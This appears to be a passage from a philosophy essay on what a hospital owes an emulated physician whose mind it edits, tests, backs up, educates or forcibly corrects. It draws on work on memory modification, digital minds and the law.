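Doubts about consciousness don't remove the problem. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance to Emma having interests comparable to a human's, and that even a 1% chance would make her treatment hard to justify. We wouldn't let an airline impose a risk of that size on its passengers.

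### Changing a mind without giving it reasons

When a colleague shows the physician a clinical trial, she can look for flaws in it, but she can't do that if engineers write its conclusion directly into her synapses. This is the main reason for a duty not to change someone's beliefs or values in a way that bypasses their reasoning. The duty also protects other people, because the engineers may be wrong. After the 2002 trial, many doctors turned against hormone therapy for almost everyone, but later analyses found that its risks depend a good deal on a woman's age when she starts. If engineers had written the stricter view into every doctor, fewer people would have been left to question it.

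Much harmless change bypasses reasoning. Children become kind partly by imitation, antidepressants alter how people see their future, and clinicians learn to find a vein by practice. A rule against all change that bypasses reasoning would forbid a skill update that the physician wanted.

The duty is more plausible if she can waive it and it is strictest where reasons matter most. There is little to debate about the normal range of potassium, so she loses little by having engineers write it in at her request. But the hospital should give her the modern arguments about whether to tell a frightened patient the whole truth, and let her reject them. It should also not edit her capacity to question her own values. Emma's aversion to reflection was perhaps the worst of her edits, because it kept her from noticing what was wrong with the rest.

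### Telling her what the engineers changed

The physician can't question an installed belief if she doesn't know anyone installed it. Erasing a memory causes a related problem. *Memory Modification and Authenticity* argues that deleting an important memory can leave a gap in the story a person tells about herself, so that she no longer understands why she acted as she did. If the physician lost her memory of the night of the missed meningitis case, she might still insist on lumbar punctures without knowing why.

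The hospital therefore seems to owe her an explanation of each update and a lasting record that includes who authorised the update, what the engineers meant to change and the test results. The record could also include the old parameters. If an edit altered one in every million of 86 trillion synapses, storing the position and former strength of each altered synapse would take about a gigabyte. Someone outside the hospital should keep a copy of the record that the engineers can't alter.

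But disclosure can defeat the purpose of an edit. Suppose the physician asks engineers to erase her memory of an assault. A detailed note would tell her part of what she wanted to forget, although reading about an event is less painful than reliving it. She could decide beforehand how much she wants to be told. The engineers might record only that they removed a memory at her request, and leave the details with a trustee.

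Disclosure also conflicts with testing, because a staged case works only if the branch believes it is real. Psychologists who deceive volunteers normally get general consent first and explain the deception afterwards. The hospital could do the same, but it would have to explain the deception before stopping the branch.

### Keeping a way back

Someone who exposes another person to a risk should, where possible, be able to repair any damage. For an emulation, this means keeping a snapshot from before each update. The synaptic strengths alone would take about 344 terabytes at four bytes each, but storing them would require few resources compared with running the emulation.

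Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve much. Saving Emma at key moments might reduce the number of people the company destroys, but it would also create more people whom the company could wrong. They also ask how often the company should save her and what would guarantee that the backups were never destroyed. Their worry about creating more people is strongest if someone runs the backups. A stored snapshot has no experiences, so a hospital that never runs it has not given anyone a life in which they could suffer.

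The snapshot also endangers the physician because a thief could start it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that software piracy can amount to kidnapping when the software is a mind. The hospital could encrypt the file and divide the key so that nobody could open it alone.

The hospital has a duty to offer her restoration, but usually should not impose it. Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 emulation roadmap, calls it a "partial death" when an emulation is destroyed and restarted without its latest memories, according to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. Restoration would erase more memories with every month she lives after an update, so the hospital should search hardest for faults in the first few weeks.

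### Damaged versions and discarded branches

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. He told Live Science that, to be safe, we should assume an emulated mouse may feel what a real mouse would feel, and give it virtual painkillers or leave out its capacity for pain. He thought that flawed early scans of people might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". Researchers might be forbidden to switch these emulations off, and he was unsure whether researchers could store them and try to make a better version.

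A failed edit could damage the physician in the same way. In ordinary life, people owe help to anyone they injure and to anyone they make wholly dependent on them, and both duties would apply to her afterwards. The duty that comes from dependence also covers the discarded branches from a test, even if they are healthy. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations while researchers select a working model among the field's ethical problems.

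The obvious objection is the cost of supporting the extra branches. If the hospital tested one update a month on ten branches and kept one as its physician each time, it would have 1,080 extra people to support after ten years. To avoid that cost, it might not test updates at all, which would make them riskier for the physician. It could instead start fewer branches or stop them within an hour, although people disagree about whether ending a branch is a death.

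The hospital could also run the branches slowly. If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson estimated, a branch at a thousandth of natural speed would cost a thousandth as much. She would feel no different, but ten years would pass outside in less than four of her days, and she could hardly hold a conversation with her daughter. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has asked whether emulations have a right to run in real time so they can take part in the rest of society. A branch the hospital created for its own purposes has a good claim to that right.

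Pausing a damaged version would at least stop any pain. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, recommends promptly putting an emulated person with a serious fault into "sleep-mode". It also argues that a guardian, such as a review board or an attorney, can consent to the creation of an emulated person, who can't be asked beforehand. The hospital could appoint a similar guardian to decide for a paused version. But a pause that nobody intends to end is hard to distinguish from deletion, so the hospital should set a review date for each case and keep funding research into a repair.

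### The knowledge to live in the present

When the physician wakes, she doesn't know the current law, how people pay for things or what rights she has as an emulation. If she was scanned at seventy, her daughter may now be seventy too. Whoever started her owes her this knowledge because they brought her into a world she can't manage without help, much as a state that resettles refugees usually owes them language classes. She also needs it to give meaningful consent to anything else. Withholding it would be a form of stunting, even if nobody changed her parameters.

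The hospital decided when she would wake and what she would find, so it is responsible for much of her ignorance. It can therefore owe her an education even though she is a competent adult who had a long career and chose to be stored. This does not require a general duty to educate adults, which would be controversial.

A more serious worry is that an employer would teach only what was useful to itself. It might explain the new drugs in detail and say nothing about other hospitals that run emulations. The physician should be able to choose her teachers, and to learn about her own position before anyone asks her to sign a contract. The hospital's duty is only to offer the teaching, and she may decline it and read novels instead.

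### False and erased memories

Philosophers were debating memory editing before anyone discussed it for emulations. In *The normativity of memory modification*, Liao and Sandberg (2008) argued that it could threaten truthfulness, appropriate moral reactions, self-knowledge, agency and moral obligations. They still concluded that people may decide for themselves whether to modify their memories, as long as they don't harm themselves or others in certain ways and have no duty to keep a particular memory.

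Erler (2010), in *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?*, discusses Lady Macbeth, who urged her husband to murder the king and is tormented by guilt. Erler thinks that if she erased the memory, she would live inauthentically because her life would rest on the false belief that she had no part in the murder. Erler thinks she would also live inauthentically if she only blunted the memory's emotional force, because she would know what she had done but would have disabled the guilt it deserves.

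Erler extends this to Elisabeth, whose classmates bullied her and never apologised. She dulls the memories, forgives her classmates and feels happier. Erler thinks forgiving and refusing to forgive are both reasonable here. But refusing was Elisabeth's own response, so she fails to be true to herself when she removes it. His objection doesn't depend on the use of technology, since he would say the same if she had dulled the memories by repeating positive mantras every day.

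The argument is more convincing for Lady Macbeth than for Elisabeth. Lady Macbeth feels guilty about a wrong she did to someone else, while Elisabeth resents a wrong done to her, which she seems entitled to let go. If resenting it and letting it go are both reasonable, it is unclear why the response her temperament happened to give her should have special authority. Erler allows that other considerations, such as relief from severe suffering, can outweigh authenticity. *The problem of moral obligation to preserve or erase memories* goes further and argues that erasing a traumatic memory can sometimes help a person meet her obligations to herself, which include looking after her well-being.

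The physician's memory of the missed meningitis case is closer to Lady Macbeth's than to Elisabeth's, though she made a mistake and didn't commit a crime. The patient's family may still want to ask her what happened. If she erased the memory, she would still be responsible, but she could no longer answer them from her own knowledge. An inquiry might propose starting a branch from an older snapshot to testify, which would mean creating a person in order to question her about something her later self had chosen to forget.

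An update could also make some of her memories painful. Once she learns that hormone therapy doesn't protect the heart, she may think of the patients to whom she recommended it. Regret would be appropriate, though guilt would not, because she followed the best evidence of her time. Bernard Williams wrote that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own feels differently about it from a bystander, and thought we would be uneasy about a driver who didn't. Engineers could suppress her regret in the same edit that corrects the belief, and the hospital might like her to be cheerful at work. She should at least know about the regret before she decides whether to have it removed.

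False memories raise the question of truth more directly. Suppose engineers teach her modern medicine through memories of an invented residency, and all the medicine is correct. She may then sincerely tell a patient that she has seen his condition forty times and that everyone recovered. The patient would be relying on forty cases that never happened. If she knows the residency was invented, she can treat it as she would a vivid training film. A hospital that trains her this way therefore has to tell her, for her patients' sake as well as her own.

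### When patients are at risk

A hospital can normally deal with an out-of-date doctor by keeping her away from patients. But suppose the doctor is an emulation running at natural speed on a computer at an Antarctic station. The station's only human doctor has died, no plane can land until spring, and several people are seriously ill. Retraining the emulation overnight would probably save them, while years of study would come too late. She refuses the retraining because she is afraid of losing part of herself.

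She may be wrong to refuse. Most people think we have a duty to rescue others when the sacrifice is small, although she might lose some memories or her patience with the sick in a night of retraining. Whether anyone may force her is a separate question. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin David Shimp donate marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the procedure, and McFall died soon afterwards. If a court won't take replaceable marrow from someone to save a life, it is hard to see why the station's crew should be allowed to rewrite part of a woman's mind.

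The comparison holds only while she declines to help. If she insisted on treating the patients with obsolete drugs, she would endanger them, and the crew could stop her. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine for a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak. The state could penalise him for adding to a risk to others, but the case concerned a fine, not forced vaccination. A doctor has a duty to keep up to date or stop practising, and the physician can meet it by stopping.

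She could also do a good deal without retraining. The crew could give her a searchable medical database, and she could use her old skills to examine the patients and talk a crew member through the treatment. They should try this before anyone mentions force.

### Altering a dangerous mind

The case for forcing a correction on an emulation is stronger if the danger comes from what it wants. Suppose a faulty update convinced the physician that very old patients are better off dead, and she killed one. She reasons clearly, understands what she did and refuses every correction.

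Existing law sometimes allows the government to change a dangerous person's mental state. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that a prison could give antipsychotic drugs to a seriously mentally ill inmate against his will if he was dangerous and the treatment was in his medical interest. The philosopher Thomas Douglas has questioned why we accept compulsory imprisonment, which takes years from a person's life, but rule out compulsory medical rehabilitation. A small edit might leave the physician free to work and see her daughter, while confinement would take nearly everything from her.

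The main argument against allowing dangerous minds to be altered is that whoever is allowed to alter them also decides which minds are dangerous. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and forcibly treated them. A prisoner can keep protesting that the authorities are wrong, but if they edit her mind she may thank them instead, and people outside would then lose one of the best ways to discover an abuse.

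The authorities can also pause an emulation, which they can't do with a human prisoner. Pausing her protects everyone and leaves her values intact. She would experience no captivity, though she might miss the rest of her daughter's life. As long as a pause works, editing her by force is hard to justify. If she had copied herself onto computers that nobody could switch off, the argument for altering the copies would be much stronger.

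The authorities could let the physician choose between a pause and an edit. Erler describes a similar offer. Years of abuse have turned a man named Carl into a violent criminal, and he has shot a policeman and been sentenced to thirty years in prison. Doctors offer him parole if he lets them erase and replace the memories of his abuse and his worst crimes. Erler thinks Carl has reason to refuse, partly because he owes it to the policeman to remember shooting him, and that the doctors should encourage therapy instead. But the choice should probably be Carl's. The physician should have the same choice, provided the authorities would have paused her anyway and were not using the pause to pressure her into agreeing.

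Another reason to be generous to her is that the hospital's own mistake made her dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that misaligned AIs may deserve compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety. The AIs' makers could preserve copies of their states and compensate them later, once better protections exist. The hospital could promise the physician the same, and it should set money aside so that someone can keep the promise.

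### Who would enforce these duties

Bostrom and Shulman assign duties to an AI's original developer, to whoever starts a particular copy, and to society. In the physician's case, those with duties would include the engineers who built the software and the hospital that restarted her. The hospital has the most direct responsibility because it chose to run her and expects to profit. But a hospital can go bankrupt, so some public body would have to take over its duties, as one does for children whose parents die.

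Emulations need this protection because they are unusually vulnerable. Sandberg noted that anyone with access to an emulation's computer could erase or change it, or copy it without leaving a trace. He proposed strict privacy, tamper-resistant hardware, and legal protection or ownership of the machine an emulation runs on, since the machine is in a sense its body.

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) asks who would enforce such rules. On the definition he uses, B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something she needs to flourish, only A can provide it, and A is free to withhold it. B becomes less vulnerable as more people can supply what she needs independently of one another. He then imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, but will implant a device that lets one man rewrite the child's personality or kill the child at any time. The man could accept this offer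 in a world of perfectly just people but not in a world of sadists. In the real world, whether he could accept depends on what would stop him from abusing the device.

A single authority could license the makers of emulations, inspect them and punish abuse. But its officials would be ordinary people with their own interests. Chomanski cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's well-being, and notes that there is little evidence that research ethics boards protect research participants. Voters could in theory hold the authority to account, but most know too little about policy to notice its failures. He therefore prefers competition. Emulations would earn money and pay protection agencies, which would look for badly treated emulations because each was a possible customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that countries competed for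 their taxes.

This comparison is somewhat uneven, because Chomanski judges central authorities by their records and competing agencies by their design. Competition also has problems specific to minds that can be edited. It works when unhappy customers leave, but an agency with access to the physician's parameters could make her happy with its service instead. Leaving is also harder for her than for a human customer, since someone has to transfer her to another machine and her old provider might secretly keep a copy. A damaged branch that can't work would have no money to pay an agency.

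Chomanski sees a similar gap for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts. He suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule could help damaged human emulations, though he admits that it would give some people a reason to look for abuse, and perhaps to want it to happen. A mixture of the two systems seems more promising than either alone. A public authority could forbid providers from editing an emulation's satisfaction or keeping a copy after she leaves, and competing trustees could check that the authority enforced the rule.

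Inspection need not expose the physician's private thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector with full access to a computer, who reports only whether a crime is taking place and then erases its memory of everything else. If that inspector were conscious, someone would owe it the same care over its erased memories as the hospital owes the physician.

### Existing rules and law

The closest thing to a professional code is Carboncopies' *Ethics Framework*, which is still in progress. It covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight, and the foundation describes it as a living document that anyone can comment on. In December 2025 Carboncopies said it was also examining informed consent and the responsibilities of researchers over time. People can register ethical concerns through an online form, and the foundation's ethics staff promise to review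 them. This may influence researchers who care about the foundation's opinion, but it gives the foundation no power over a company like OpenMind.

Chile has gone furthest in protecting minds by law. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law especially protect brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that a headset had collected from the brain of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. That ruling concerned recordings from a living man, and Chile's civil code defines persons as individuals of the human species and provides that a person ends at natural death. A court could read the amendment as protecting the physician's original scan, but it would have to interpret the code's definition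 of a person very broadly to protect the emulation herself.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices and software that measure or influence the nervous system, and the data they produce. It calls for governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment. The recommendation doesn't bind states, and a hospital could argue that it doesn't apply to an emulation, which has only a model of a nervous system.

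Neither measure was written for emulations, and other laws would probably help the physician even less. The European Union's data-protection regulation doesn't cover the dead, so it might not protect her scan. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 ruled out legal personhood for artificial intelligence, and a court in either state might well classify her as one. In most places she would probably be treated legally as a file belonging to the computer's owner.

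The physician could have prepared for this before her scan by leaving money in a trust. American law already allows trusts for the care of a pet, which can't own property or sue, and a court can appoint someone to enforce the terms. An emulation is not a pet, but many states also allow trusts for other private purposes. Most of those states started from a model law that limits such trusts to 21 years, though some have since extended the period. Under the 21-year limit, her protection would have run out nine years before she woke.
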